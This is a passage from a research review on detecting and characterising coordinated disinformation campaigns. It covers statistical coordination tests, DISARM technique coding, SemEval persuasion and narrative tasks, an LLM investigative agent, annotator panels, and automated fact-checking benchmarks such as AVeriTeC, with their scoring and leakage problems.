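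These figures leave out accounts with too few posts to compare. Silva and colleagues could score only about half of the 9,800 campaign accounts and fewer than 4% of the 142,000 controls. Campaign accounts therefore made up about half of the scored accounts, compared with about 6% of the full dataset. The precision they report for the highest-ranked accounts would be lower on a live platform, where campaign accounts are rarer.

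In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) examine timing, which Silva and colleagues leave out. Given that two accounts used the same item, they test whether the accounts used it unusually close together in time. They also calculate how large a campaign must be for anyone to detect it.

First they convert each pair's p-value into a score, −ln(p) − 1. The average score is 0 for independent accounts, and a p-value of 0.05 gives a score of about 2. The signal of a campaign is the average score among all pairs of its members. If k of n accounts belong to the campaign, two boundaries matter:

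- Below the smaller of √(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)) and √2 × n/k², no test can reliably tell whether the campaign exists, however much computing power it uses.
- Above the smaller of √n / (k − 1) and √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1)), a fast test can detect it.

For 100 campaign accounts among 10,000, these boundaries are about 0.31 and 1.01. For 200 campaign accounts, they fall to about 0.20 and 0.36. A large campaign is easier to detect because it contains many more pairs of accounts, so weak evidence about each pair adds up. Splitting a campaign into small, unconnected groups would make it harder to find. The formulas assume that the pairs are independent and that the campaign is a single uniform group, so they are only a guide for real campaigns.

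Iannucci and colleagues compared four null models of timing on all 26 campaigns and seven traces. For each combination of campaign and trace, they estimated whether the signal was strong enough for easy detection. They then tried to recover the campaign accounts with a fast algorithm, giving it the number of accounts to find.

| What the null model keeps from the real data | Combinations predicted to be easy | Median F1 |
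|---|---|---|
| The period in which people used the trace | 84% | 0.36 |
| The period in which each account was active | 81% | 0.40 |
| Each account's dates and daily rhythm | 54% | 0.24 |
| When each item was popular | 36% | 0.18 |

Using only reposts and the second null model, the new algorithm reached a median F1 of 0.62, the highest in the comparison. The best earlier method had a median F1 of 0.39 on the same campaigns.

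The cruder null models did best, which is odd because they treat ordinary daily rhythms and the rush to share a viral post as signs of coordination, and so should produce more false positives. Iannucci and colleagues suspect an artefact of the benchmark. The second null model spreads an account's actions over the whole period in which it was active. Under this model, two accounts acting within minutes of each other is much more surprising if they are campaign accounts with years of history than if they are controls with only a few days of posts. The benchmark may also contain mostly careless campaigns, since those that hid their timing better may also have escaped detection by the platform.

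The study also undermines the common argument that a cluster is suspicious because it is denser than chance would produce. Real users form dense groups for many reasons. Under the third null model, 51 combinations were undetectable according to the theory. In 47 of them, an algorithm that searched for dense clusters still found one that was denser than chance would produce, but these clusters contained almost none of the campaign (median F1 0.00).

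Combining traces helped less than the theory predicts. If a campaign left equally strong evidence in each of M independent traces, combining them would lower the boundaries by a factor of √M. In practice, most pairs of accounts overlapped in only one or two of the seven traces, and different parts of a campaign used different traces. Under every null model, combining traces made a campaign easy to detect only if it was already easy to detect from at least one trace alone. Luceri and colleagues got a more encouraging result from merging networks, though the two studies grouped the campaigns and scored the accounts differently.

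### Campaigns written by language models

Text similarity was the weakest trace in the tests by Luceri and colleagues, and a language model can weaken it further by wording every post differently. In *Lost in Transformation*, Grimme, Pohl and colleagues proposed looking for machine-written messages instead. They found that even an unreliable classifier could reveal a campaign if enough of these messages appeared at the same time.

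Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, takes this idea from controlled experiments to real election data. The first step was to generate messages with GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, and insert them into streams of real posts, which gave perfect labels for testing several detectors of machine-written text. The best was RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model often trained for classification. The method then combines the detector's results for individual messages separately by user, period and topic. A concentration of artificial messages in one of these groups may point to a small campaign, even if no single message is convincing evidence.

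Combining a detector's results across a person's messages can make false accusations much rarer. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of human messages and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least ten of a person's 20 messages is about one in 100 million. Real errors are not independent, however. The detector may repeatedly flag someone whose formal style resembles a language model's, and combining the results would make the mistake look more certain.

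On synthetic campaigns, the method recovered clear patterns of the planted activity. In posts about the 2024 US presidential election, it found a growing amount of AI-generated content and coordinated activity across users, periods and emerging topics. The synthetic test is the stronger evidence that the method works, because the researchers knew the correct answer. The true origin of the election posts is unknown, so a rise in flagged posts could also come from ordinary people using AI to write or polish their posts, or from topics on which the detector makes more mistakes. However, the accounts that Linvill and Warren found before the same election show that campaigns of this kind existed.

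In *Artificial Social Media Campaign Creation for Benchmarking and Challenging Detection Approaches*, Pohl, Assenmacher and colleagues justify using synthetic campaigns on the practical grounds that platforms' restrictions on sharing data have left researchers short of benchmarks. Such campaigns also avoid the bias towards operations that a platform caught, though they have the same limits as all simulated data.

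### Telling inauthentic groups from fans and activists

The main objection to all these methods is that fans and activists coordinate too, as campaigners did in the UK election study by Nizzoli and colleagues. A similarity network provides evidence about whether accounts act independently, but whether they are inauthentic depends on who controls them and whether they mislead people about it. Ten fans following a shared plan can leave the same traces as one operator with ten accounts. Simulated language-model agents have also coordinated without instructions, so similar behaviour does not prove that someone planned it.

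One reply is that paid campaigners behave differently from volunteers. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* examines astroturfing, in which a campaign imitates a grassroots movement, and finds very similar patterns across countries and periods. The study's explanation is that the people posting do not care about the cause, so many put little effort into giving their accounts distinct personalities or varying their posts. It argues that such patterns are hard to hide, because any campaign has to coordinate its message and few can afford close supervision.

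The argument is plausible for careless operations, which may be most of the operations in takedown data. It is weaker for an operation like the one in Moldova, whose curators supervised participants closely and had them vary their wording. Language models also make it easy to give each account its own writing style. Some genuine supporters also put in little effort, for example by letting an app post identical messages for them.

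A better null model could also help, since it can allow for popular items, busy accounts and daily routines, but it cannot remove the problem entirely. If the model treats all the similarity among fans as normal, it will also miss a campaign whose accounts behave like fans. Iannucci and colleagues found this trade-off in their tests, where the null models that best described the controls also absorbed more of the campaigns' signal.

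The choice of controls can also change a study's conclusion. Iannucci and colleagues cite a 2025 reanalysis of claims that different states had coordinated their operations on Twitter. Once the researchers included ordinary accounts for comparison, they found no statistical evidence of such coordination. Controls are therefore essential, but those in the takedown benchmark do not answer the objection about activists, because the datasets have only two labels, campaign and control, and none for groups that coordinate honestly. Luceri and colleagues' classifier scored highly at separating state campaigns from people who used the same hashtags, but those scores do not measure how often it would flag a trade union or a fan club.

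A fairer test would include such groups and report the false positive rate for them separately. Until researchers run one, the final decision depends on evidence from outside the similarity network. Some behaviour is suspicious in itself, such as accounts taking turns using the same handle. Platforms can check whether one person logs in to many accounts. Reporters can go undercover, as they did in Moldova.

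## Tests of systems that describe a campaign's techniques and narratives

After investigators find a suspicious group of accounts, they still need to work out what the group is doing. This step, called characterisation, covers the operators' techniques and narratives (recurring storylines), the people they target and who is probably behind the operation.

The Lithuanian organisation Debunk.org studied Sprinter, a group of pro-Kremlin accounts on X that seemed to come back after being suspended. X gives every account a permanent ID number, and the investigators found only two numbers behind the changing names. The operators had renamed their accounts, according to Debunk.org's *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)*. Anyone tracking such a network therefore has to follow the ID numbers instead of the names.

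Researchers have mostly tested how well software identifies techniques and narratives, because people can label these from the posts alone. Identifying the operator usually requires other evidence.

### The DISARM catalogue

Work on DISARM began in 2017, and its developers launched it in 2019 under the name AMITT, according to the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Framework*. They modelled it on ATT&CK, a catalogue of the methods hackers use. Version 1.6.1 divides an operation into four phases: plan, prepare, execute and assess. The phases contain 16 tactics, which are the operator's goals at each stage. The tactics contain 391 techniques, the actions that serve those goals, of which 103 are main techniques and 288 are more specific sub-techniques.

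One main technique is T0049, Flood Information Space, which belongs to the tactic TA17, Maximise Exposure, in the execute phase. The DISARM Foundation's *Technique T0049* defines it as flooding sources of information, such as social media feeds, with a high volume of inauthentic content. The aim may be to steer a conversation, drown out opposing views or make genuine information harder to find.

If 200 fake accounts posted 5,000 comments claiming that an election would be cancelled, an analyst would record the code T0049 and keep links to the comments as evidence. Colleagues in another country could then count the case alongside their own without translating the report. The World Health Organization used the codes across several languages when countering anti-vaccination campaigns in Europe.

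The same 5,000 comments could fit either T0049 or its sub-technique T0049.008, which covers flooding that aims to bury other information rather than promote the campaign's own message. According to the DISARM Foundation's *Technique T0049.008*, analysts should infer the motive when choosing between the two codes.

Debunk.org warns that two analysts may file the same behaviour under different DISARM techniques. It also advises analysts to record which version of DISARM they used, because codes change. Two of its reports list T0090, Create Inauthentic Accounts, which version 1.6.1 no longer includes. It is unclear how often analysts disagree about DISARM codes, but researchers have measured agreement on a related task, labelling persuasion techniques in news articles.

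### Persuasion techniques in news articles

Much of this work has taken place at SemEval, an annual series of competitions in which teams test language software on the same data. For *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020) had six professional annotators mark 8,981 passages in 536 English articles. Each passage used one of 14 techniques, such as loaded language, appeals to fear or whataboutism (answering criticism by accusing the critic of hypocrisy).

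In one part of the competition, systems had to find the passages that used a technique. The best F1 was 0.52, with partial credit for overlapping passages. In the other part, systems had to name the technique in a passage that people had already marked. The best F1 was 0.64, against 0.25 for a simple program that looked only at the passage's length. A tool for real investigations would have to do both, so some errors from the two steps would add up.

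Performance also varied greatly between techniques. The winning system's F1 was nearly 0.8 for loaded language, the most common technique, but below 0.1 for a rare category that grouped bandwagon appeals with comparisons to Hitler.

For the 2023 competition, the organisers expanded the list to 23 techniques and the data to six languages. In *Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation*, Stefanovitch and Piskorski (2023) measured agreement among the roughly 40 annotators using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

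The annotators had studied a 60-page guide and practised on sample articles, but their agreement (α) was only 0.342, below the usual recommended minimum of 0.667. The two curators, experienced annotators who helped settle the final labels, reached 0.588 with each other. When two annotators had marked almost the same passage, they disagreed on 4% of the labels for loaded language but on half of those for whataboutism. With a few exceptions, software scored best on the techniques that people labelled consistently.

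Stefanovitch and Piskorski attribute most of the disagreement to annotators not following the definitions, rather than to real differences of opinion. Some media analysts used background knowledge, which the guide forbade, or considered whether a statement was true, which the guide did not require. Better training might help with some labels. The weaker half of the annotators disagreed about false dilemmas every time, while the stronger half disagreed 15% of the time. But even the stronger half disagreed 60% of the time about red herrings, which are irrelevant points that distract from the argument.

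Even a perfect classifier of this kind could not identify disinformation by itself, because the same techniques appear in other writing. Da San Martino and colleagues illustrate repetition with "I have a dream", and loaded language with a headline about outrage at Donald Trump's remarks on disinfectant. They also left out techniques that annotators could not judge from the article alone, including card stacking, the selective use of facts, which can mislead people without saying anything false.

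### Narratives

*SemEval 2025 Task 10* (Piskorski, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) tested systems on identifying the narratives in about 2,400 articles on climate change and the war in Ukraine. Systems had to choose from a fixed list of broad narratives and sub-narratives. For example, the narrative that Russia is the victim included the sub-narrative that the West is Russophobic.

Most articles had more than one label, so the organisers calculated an F1 score for each article and averaged the results. If an article has three sub-narratives and a system predicts two, one of them correct, the system's precision is 1/2, its recall is 1/3 and its F1 score is 0.4. The best average scores were not much higher than 0.4.

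| Language | Best F1 | Annotators' α | Labels per test article |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.44 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| Bulgarian | 0.46 | 0.64 | 2.4 |
| Portuguese | 0.48 | 0.39 | 4.0 |
| Russian | 0.52 | 0.42 | 3.1 |
| Hindi | 0.54 | 0.38 | 1.3 |

Disagreement among annotators does not fully explain the low scores. The Bulgarian annotators agreed with each other far more than the others did, yet the best Bulgarian score was the second lowest of the five languages' best scores. The team behind the Hindi result scored only between 0.03 and 0.17 in the other four languages, so it probably benefited from something peculiar to the Hindi data. The most consistent team averaged 0.44 across all five languages.

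In another part of the competition, systems had to choose from 22 roles, such as peacemaker, tyrant or scapegoat, for the people and organisations in an article. The best systems gave exactly the right roles to 41% of mentions in English and 59% in Portuguese. Such labels could help to show whom a campaign attacks, but not which audience it is trying to reach.

These classifiers also cannot discover new narratives, because they choose from a fixed list, which reflects the interests of media analysts at Western institutions. The organisers used software to select articles that were likely to contain persuasive language, so the articles were not typical news. Most importantly, a narrative label does not show that an article belongs to a campaign, because a columnist can sincerely believe that the West is Russophobic. Narrative labels are therefore more useful for describing accounts that investigators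 already suspect than for finding a campaign.

### An AI agent that investigates a campaign

The agent built by Tseng and colleagues works with accounts and their activity instead of single articles. A single language model carries out the investigation in 15 rounds and saves its findings for the next round:

1. In the first round, the model collects basic facts about the data, such as the number of accounts and the dates covered. It does not look for anything suspicious yet, which is meant to stop it from settling on an explanation too early.
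2. In each of the other 14 rounds, it picks a DISARM technique. This may be one it has not tried or one related to a promising earlier result.
3. It writes a hypothesis. For T0049, it expected comments to come in bursts, with some hours more than three standard deviations above the average.
4. It writes and runs database queries to test the hypothesis, then rates the strength of the evidence from 0 to 10.
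5. It splits the finding into three claims that can be checked separately.
6. The system turns each claim into a rule, such as "the account was created in August 2018", applies it to every account and compares the result with the labels.

A claim passes if it states a clear threshold and has a p-value below 0.05 and an odds ratio of at least 3. The odds ratio, (TP × TN) / (FP × FN), is the odds that a campaign account fits the rule divided by the odds that an ordinary account does.

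| Data | Claims that passed | Techniques that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram, Moldovan election | 16 of 42 (38%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| X, campaign against Guo Wengui | 8 of 42 (19%) | 5 of 14 (36%) |
| Both | 24 of 84 (29%) | 14 of 28 (50%) |

Chance alone cannot explain these results. If none of the 84 claims were connected with the campaigns, only about four would be expected to reach a p-value below 0.05, and some of those would have too low an odds ratio.

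The 50% figure for techniques includes every technique for which at least one of its three claims passed. The totals imply that all three claims passed for at most four of the 28 techniques. Because the test used labels for accounts, not for techniques, it can show that a trait is more common among campaign accounts, but not that the model attached the right DISARM code to it.

An odds ratio of 3 is also a low threshold for identifying individual accounts. Suppose a rule fits half of the 584 bots in the Telegram data and a quarter of the other 29,713 accounts. Its odds ratio is 3, so it passes, but it flags 292 bots and about 7,400 ordinary accounts, so its precision is under 4%. Such a rule might still be useful as one clue among several.

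The most striking result from X was a burst of new accounts in August 2018. Of the accounts created that month, 97% belonged to the Chinese state-backed campaign against Guo Wengui, a businessman and dissident. Human analysts had already noticed this pattern in the full takedown data. Campaign accounts also made up 80% of the sample, so flagging every account would have given a precision of 80%. If a rule that flagged only accounts created that month separated campaign accounts from others equally well in a population where 1% of accounts belonged to the campaign, its precision would be about 8%.

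The agent found more than 30 extra bots on Telegram, which is better evidence of its practical value. They would add about 5% to the known total. Specialists judged that the accounts' behaviour was consistent with automation or coordination, but they had no internal platform data to confirm it.

The agent also missed signals that people had used. On X, some pairs of accounts repeatedly retweeted the same posts within about ten minutes of each other over several days. None of the agent's claims covered this pattern, although timing was one of the strongest signals in the coordination tests on takedown data. A likely reason is that each claim became a rule about single accounts, whereas synchronised posting involves more than one account. On Telegram, the agent missed accounts that were active for many days in a row and accounts that kept sharing the same links to AI-generated videos.

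A run of 15 rounds took about 35 minutes of model time and cost $11.40. This is far less than an analyst's time would cost, but it excludes collecting the data, labelling the accounts and reviewing the findings. The need for labels is the main obstacle to using the procedure on a new campaign. Without them, the system cannot calculate an odds ratio, and the investigator has only the model's own rating of its evidence. In the study, 60 of the 84 claims failed when the researchers compared them with labels, so an analyst without labels would have to check each claim by other means.

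### Panels of language models

Another approach imitates how people produce labels. In *Multi-Agentic System Leveraging Open-Source LLMs to Mitigate Disinformation Threats*, Kula and Tamajka (2026) built a panel of one leader and three annotators. The annotators received identical instructions but ran on different language models so that their knowledge would differ.

The leader gives all three annotators a text and asks each for a label and a justification. If they agree on a label, the leader records it. If not, the leader runs a debate of up to 20 rounds, in which the annotators can read one another's arguments and change their labels. If they still disagree, the leader chooses the label. The panel cannot search the internet, because Kula and Tamajka wanted it to recognise disinformation that fact-checkers had not yet written about.

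On 152 Polish texts, the panel caught 48 of the 49 that experts had labelled as disinformation, but it also flagged 17 of the other 103. Its recall was 0.98 and its precision 0.74. Its accuracy was 0.88, slightly below the 0.91 of GPT-5.2 alone. That is a difference of only four or five texts, too few to show clearly which is better overall. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged fewer texts than the panel but missed more disinformation, with a recall of 0.84.

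Kula and Tamajka also compared the panel with one of its members on a different task, deciding whether Bulgarian tweets contained a verifiable factual claim. The panel scored 0.80 and the single model 0.78, so debate added little. The panel's high recall on Polish texts is limited evidence for their claim that it can match human annotators, because they did not measure how well individual people did on the same texts and recall does not measure false alarms.

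Debate can also hide which techniques are hard to judge, because a panel's final consensus does not show where the annotators first disagreed. In the SemEval projects, the organisers identified these techniques by measuring agreement before the annotators discussed their labels. Kula and Tamajka save the full debate, so a reviewer could look for texts on which the annotators first disagreed. Models with similar training may also agree on the same mistake.

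The panel labels one text at a time, so it cannot detect whether 200 accounts have posted the same one. The agent looks for patterns across accounts, but its interpretation goes unchallenged until people review the findings. An entry in the 2025 narrative competition suggests that panels could help with characterisation. It used several language models, each specialising in particular narratives, and came third in English with an F1 of 0.41.

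### Judgements that remain with analysts

Tseng and colleagues leave the final classification of accounts to people. Their agent lists clues but provides no rule for weighing them, and a clue's weight depends on context. Identical comments, for instance, are a common sign of coordination, but ordinary users also post the same short phrases and emojis.

Behaviour alone is also not enough to distinguish between two bot farms that are active at the same time, or between bots and paid humans. Analysts knew that the bots in the Moldovan data overlapped with a network in Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine, and that its operators had moved from repetitive comments to more varied, AI-generated ones. An agent with access to only one dataset cannot infer this history.

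Intent is harder still, because people with different motives can post the same things. Building a benchmark for intent would require knowing what the operators wanted, which investigators usually learn only from leaked documents, undercover work or former participants. Without that knowledge, a model's answer can match an analyst's and both can be wrong.

Attribution has a similar problem, since unrelated operators can use the same techniques. In the Sprinter case, the clues to a possible operator came from the content. The accounts and a Belarusian Telegram channel published identical material, including a post that someone had apparently put through Google Translate. Debunk.org concluded only that Belarusian state actors were potentially involved. Software could have found the matching posts, but whoever ran the accounts could have copied them without working for the channel.

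Analysts also have to decide how to respond, and DISARM has a separate list of 140 countermeasures for this. Volunteers included censorship in the list because authoritarian governments use it. The DISARM Foundation advises caution with the list and leaves users to judge what is ethical and proportionate.

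## Benchmark tests of automated fact-checking

Automated fact-checking systems try to determine whether a campaign's claims are true by comparing them with evidence. None of the methods described so far can determine this. On current benchmarks, the best systems do fairly well on claims that are plainly true or false, but they rarely recognise a claim that misleads by leaving something out.

### The fact-checking pipeline

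Suppose that fake accounts support the mayor of Eastport, an imaginary town, who took office in January 2024. They post: "Burglaries in Eastport fell by 20% in the mayor's first year." Police recorded 1,000 burglaries in 2023, 800 in 2024 and 1,300 in 2025. The statistic is correct, but burglaries are now 30% higher than before the mayor took office. A complete fact-checking system would handle the post in five steps, and each can go wrong:

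1. Select claims worth checking. A classifier looks for factual claims that matter to the public. It might skip this post as ordinary political boasting, or extract only "burglaries fell by 20%" and lose the period.
2. Match the claim to earlier fact-checks. Software ranks published fact-checks by how similar they are to the post, and a person or a second model decides whether the best match covers the same claim. This is called claim matching. Here the best match might be an article from early 2025 that rated the 20% fall as true, before anyone knew the 2025 figure. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) was a competition in claim matching across languages, which matters when a story has already been checked abroad.
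3. Retrieve evidence. The system searches the web or a fixed collection of documents, by keyword or by similarity of meaning. A search for the words of the claim would mostly return reports about 2024. To find the rise, the system has to ask what happened next.
4. Reach a verdict. A language model reads the evidence and chooses a label. It might choose "supported" because the number is right, or "refuted" because burglaries rose overall.
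5. Write a justification. The model explains its verdict, and may invent a source. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, asked ChatGPT about the vitamins in dandelion greens. Its verdict was correct, but it cited a statement by the US Department of Agriculture that does not exist.

The questions asked in step 3 make a large difference to whether a search finds complete evidence. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports a small test on 20 real claims. Searching for the claim alone found complete evidence for six of them. Adding questions written by a language model raised this to nine, and questions written by people raised it to 16.

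Better searches do not help if the system mishandles the evidence they find. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, traced the errors of a system built on a small language model, using 293 benchmark claims. They first tested it on tiny collections that contained little except the evidence human annotators had used. A single search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence either supported or refuted. In 33 of these cases, the model had received the complete evidence. It failed to reach a verdict in 15 of them, and in the other 18 it reached one that the system's safety rules overturned.

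One claim was that Labor Day does not honour workers' contributions. The model's written reasoning correctly described this as false, but its verdict was "supported". A rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage supported the claim.

Pavlíček and colleagues next ran the same claims against full collections, including about 20 million passages from Wikipedia. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, and letting the model plan additional searches did not restore it. Retrieval and judgement therefore both limit such systems. The exact proportions may not apply to larger models, and the researchers had already used these claims while developing the system.

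### From FEVER to AVeriTeC

The first widely used benchmark was FEVER, which James Thorne and colleagues released in 2018. Annotators wrote claims based on Wikipedia sentences and altered some of them to make them false, as in "Telemundo is an English-language television network". A system had to find the relevant sentences and label each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Because the false claims were derived from Wikipedia sentences, Wikipedia nearly always contained a sentence that contradicted them, but such a ready correction seldom exists for real rumours.

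MultiFC, released in 2019, used real claims from 26 fact-checking organisations. Its evidence came from automated search-engine queries, which often returned the fact-checks themselves.

AVeriTeC contains 4,568 real claims that 50 organisations had fact-checked. One annotator reworded each claim to make sense on its own. A second wrote questions about it, answered them using a search tool restricted to web pages published before the claim, and chose a verdict. A third chose a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If the two verdicts differed, two new annotators repeated these steps, and the developers discarded the claim if they disagreed too. This process makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes many contested claims.

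AVeriTeC has four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. The last covers claims on which sources disagree and true claims that omit important context. In one example from 2020, a politician said the United States had reduced its greenhouse gas emissions. Emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The Eastport claim would belong in the same category.

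### How the AVeriTeC score works

A system could guess the right verdict without finding any evidence, so AVeriTeC gives credit only if the evidence is adequate. The original score compares the system's questions and answers with those of the annotators:

u = (1/|Y|) × max Σ f(ŷ, y)

Y is the set of the annotators' question-and-answer pairs, and |Y| is the number of pairs. The function f measures, from 0 to 1, how much the wording of one of the system's pairs (ŷ) overlaps with that of one of the annotators' pairs (y). The sum runs over a one-to-one matching of the two sets, and "max" means the scorer uses the matching with the highest total. The AVeriTeC score is the share of claims for which u is at least 0.25 and the verdict is correct.

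For the Eastport claim, the annotators might have two pairs, one about the fall in 2024 and one about the rise in 2025. If a system's best answer about 2024 has an overlap of 0.4 and it finds nothing about 2025, u is 0.4/2 = 0.2, and the system gets no credit, whatever its verdict. If the overlap were 0.5, u would be 0.25 and the evidence would pass, even though the more important evidence, about 2025, was missing.

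Word overlap can also give valid evidence a low score. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues had people annotate 100 claims a second time, the two sets of questions and answers scored only 0.22 against each other, below the cutoff. Annotators often checked the same claim in different but equally valid ways. For a claim about drinking in South Africa, one could cite the country's rank in Africa and another its average consumption in litres.

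*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found almost no correlation between this score and human ratings of the evidence. One system's evidence scored highly because its wording was similar to that of the annotators' evidence, even though its figures contradicted theirs.

For the 2025 competition, the organisers therefore switched to a measure called Ev2R. A language model splits the annotators' evidence into single facts and checks what share of them the system's evidence supports. This share must be above 0.5. Ev2R scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with human ratings of how fully the system's evidence covered the annotators', which is much better but still moderate. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) lists both scores for five teams on the same claims, and the team with the highest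 old score (0.49) had the lowest new one (0.20).

### Results of the 2024 and 2025 competitions

Twenty-one teams entered the AVeriTeC shared task in 2024. The winning team, TUDA_MAI, used GPT-4o and scored 0.63, against 0.11 for the organisers' baseline. In 2025 the organisers allowed only models that anyone can download, and systems had to run on a single graphics card and average at most one minute per claim. The winning team, CTU AIC, scored 0.33.

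The claims, the evidence measure and the rules had all changed, so the lower scores do not mean that fact-checking systems got worse. The smaller models were probably not the main cause, because the winning system scored 0.27 when the organisers ran it with GPT-4o. However, they had not adapted the system to that model.

The table shows the AVeriTeC score for each correct verdict.

| System | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflicting or cherry-picking |
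|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUDA_MAI, 1st in 2024 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| HUMANE, 2nd in 2024 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Dunamu-ml, 4th in 2024 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Average, 2024 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| CTU AIC, 1st in 2025 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Average, 2025 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The 2025 figures for the two rarer verdicts are based on very few claims. Only about 17 of the 1,000 test claims had conflicting evidence or cherry-picking, so the winner's score of 0.06 amounts to one correct answer. The 2024 test had over 100 such claims, and no team scored above 0.21 on them.

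The score requires both the evidence and the verdict to be right, so some of these failures come from poor evidence rather than wrong verdicts. But the verdict step is weak even when the evidence is good. Schlichtkrull and colleagues gave their 2023 baseline the annotators' own evidence, and its F1 was 0.74 for refuted claims and 0.15 for conflicting ones. The program labelled a claim conflicting whenever one answer seemed to support it and another seemed to refute it. About nine in ten of these labels were wrong, often because the program treated harmless background information as a refutation.

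Language models also tend to use the two rarer labels too often, so some teams prevented their systems from using them. This can raise the overall score, because 72% of the 2025 test claims were refuted, but the system then mislabels every cherry-picked statistic. In the 2024 competition, human raters read samples of the evidence that systems had retrieved. When the raters judged the evidence conflicting, the systems had answered "refuted" 54% of the time. A system that did this with the Eastport claim would call a correct police statistic false, and the mayor's supporters could easily prove the system wrong.

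Numbers caused trouble in general. The 2025 winner scored 0.17 on claims about numbers and 0.40 on claims about events and properties.

### Claims with images

Many false posts combine a sentence with a picture. The picture may be edited, or genuine but from another place or year. If the Eastport accounts had attached a photograph of an empty police cell, a checker would also need to know where and when it was taken.

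*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to verify image-text claims. As in AVeriTeC, a verdict counted only if the evidence passed a threshold. Six teams entered the final test and all beat the baseline. The winning team, HUMANE, scored 0.55. The third-placed system was simple, according to *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026). It ran one reverse image search for each picture, to find other pages showing it, and made one request to a language model for each claim.

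### Models that search the web in 2026

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, tested six language models on claims that fact-checkers published between October and December 2025. Each model ran inside DEFAME, an agent that decides what to search for, reads the results and searches again if necessary. The strictest test used 154 claims that none of the models seemed able to check from memory.

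The claims had three possible verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough evidence. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. The last row shows what a program would score if it called every claim refuted.

| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 59% | 0.51 |
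| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 64% | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 62% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49% | 0.39 |
| Always "refuted" | 68% | 0.27 |

No model beat the trivial program on accuracy, though all of them did on macro-F1. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the highest accuracy of the six but only the fourth-best macro-F1, so it probably did well on refuted claims and worse on the others. With only 154 claims, differences of a few points could be due to chance. Each search returned just three web pages, and stronger models have come out since, so these results are not an upper limit on what AI can do.

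### Fact-checks that leak into the evidence

Benchmark scores can also overstate how well a system would do on a new claim, partly because the evidence may contain the answer. Once a fact-checker has published an article about a claim, a search for that claim is likely to find the article or a page that repeats it. Using such articles is sensible in practice, and claim matching depends on it, but it does not test whether a system can check a claim that nobody has checked before.

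Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, measured this leakage in MultiFC. They searched the evidence for web addresses of fact-checking sites and for telltale phrases, and found apparent leaks for 69.7% of 16,244 false or misleading claims. The evidence for a story about a castaway supposedly found through Google Earth included the words "The story is a hoax".

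They then trained a language model on the dataset. On claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, it was right 59% of the time when there was leaked text and 26% of the time when there was none. It also did worse on the claims with leaked text when that text was removed, so the gap was not simply due to those claims being easier.

AVeriTeC has largely fixed this problem by excluding pages published after the claim. Some leaks remain, because Google sometimes gets a page's date wrong and because one organisation may check a claim before another does. Schlichtkrull and colleagues estimated that about 6% of the answers in the development set came from fact-checking sites.

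A mistake with date formats caused a larger leak in the 2024 competition, putting some fact-checks into the documents supplied for the 1,215 newest test claims. The average score was 0.30 on those claims and 0.27 on the other 1,000, and the ranking of teams barely changed. The leak may not explain the whole difference, because a team that used Google instead of the supplied documents also did slightly better on the newer claims. The organisers have since released a corrected collection.

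The supplied documents also make the task easier because they always include the evidence, which is not true of the web. The organisers found the documents partly by searching for the annotators' questions and answers, then added the pages the annotators had used.

Letting models search the live web removes this advantage but can bring back the original leak. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) uses the term "search-time contamination" for cases where an agent finds the answer online during a test. All the claims that He and colleagues used came from published fact-checks. They filtered out claims that the models could check from memory, but such a filter does not stop a model with web access from finding the fact-check.

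### Answers the model already knows

A model may also have learned the answer in training. The claims in AVeriTeC's development set date from October 2020 or earlier, and most current models have since been trained on text about the events. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, given no evidence, chose the right verdict for 53% of these claims. InFact, a system that used the same model with the supplied documents, was right for 72%. The 53% score is only weak evidence that GPT-4o remembered the answers, because always answering "refuted" would have scored 61%.

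He and colleagues tested memory more directly by asking each model to write a fact-check of a claim without searching, then comparing the evidence in it with the evidence in the human fact-check. If the two were similar enough on three measures, they flagged the claim as one the model might be able to check from memory. They flagged between 17% of the claims (for GPT-5.2) and 29% (for Qwen3.5), although the claims dated from late 2025.

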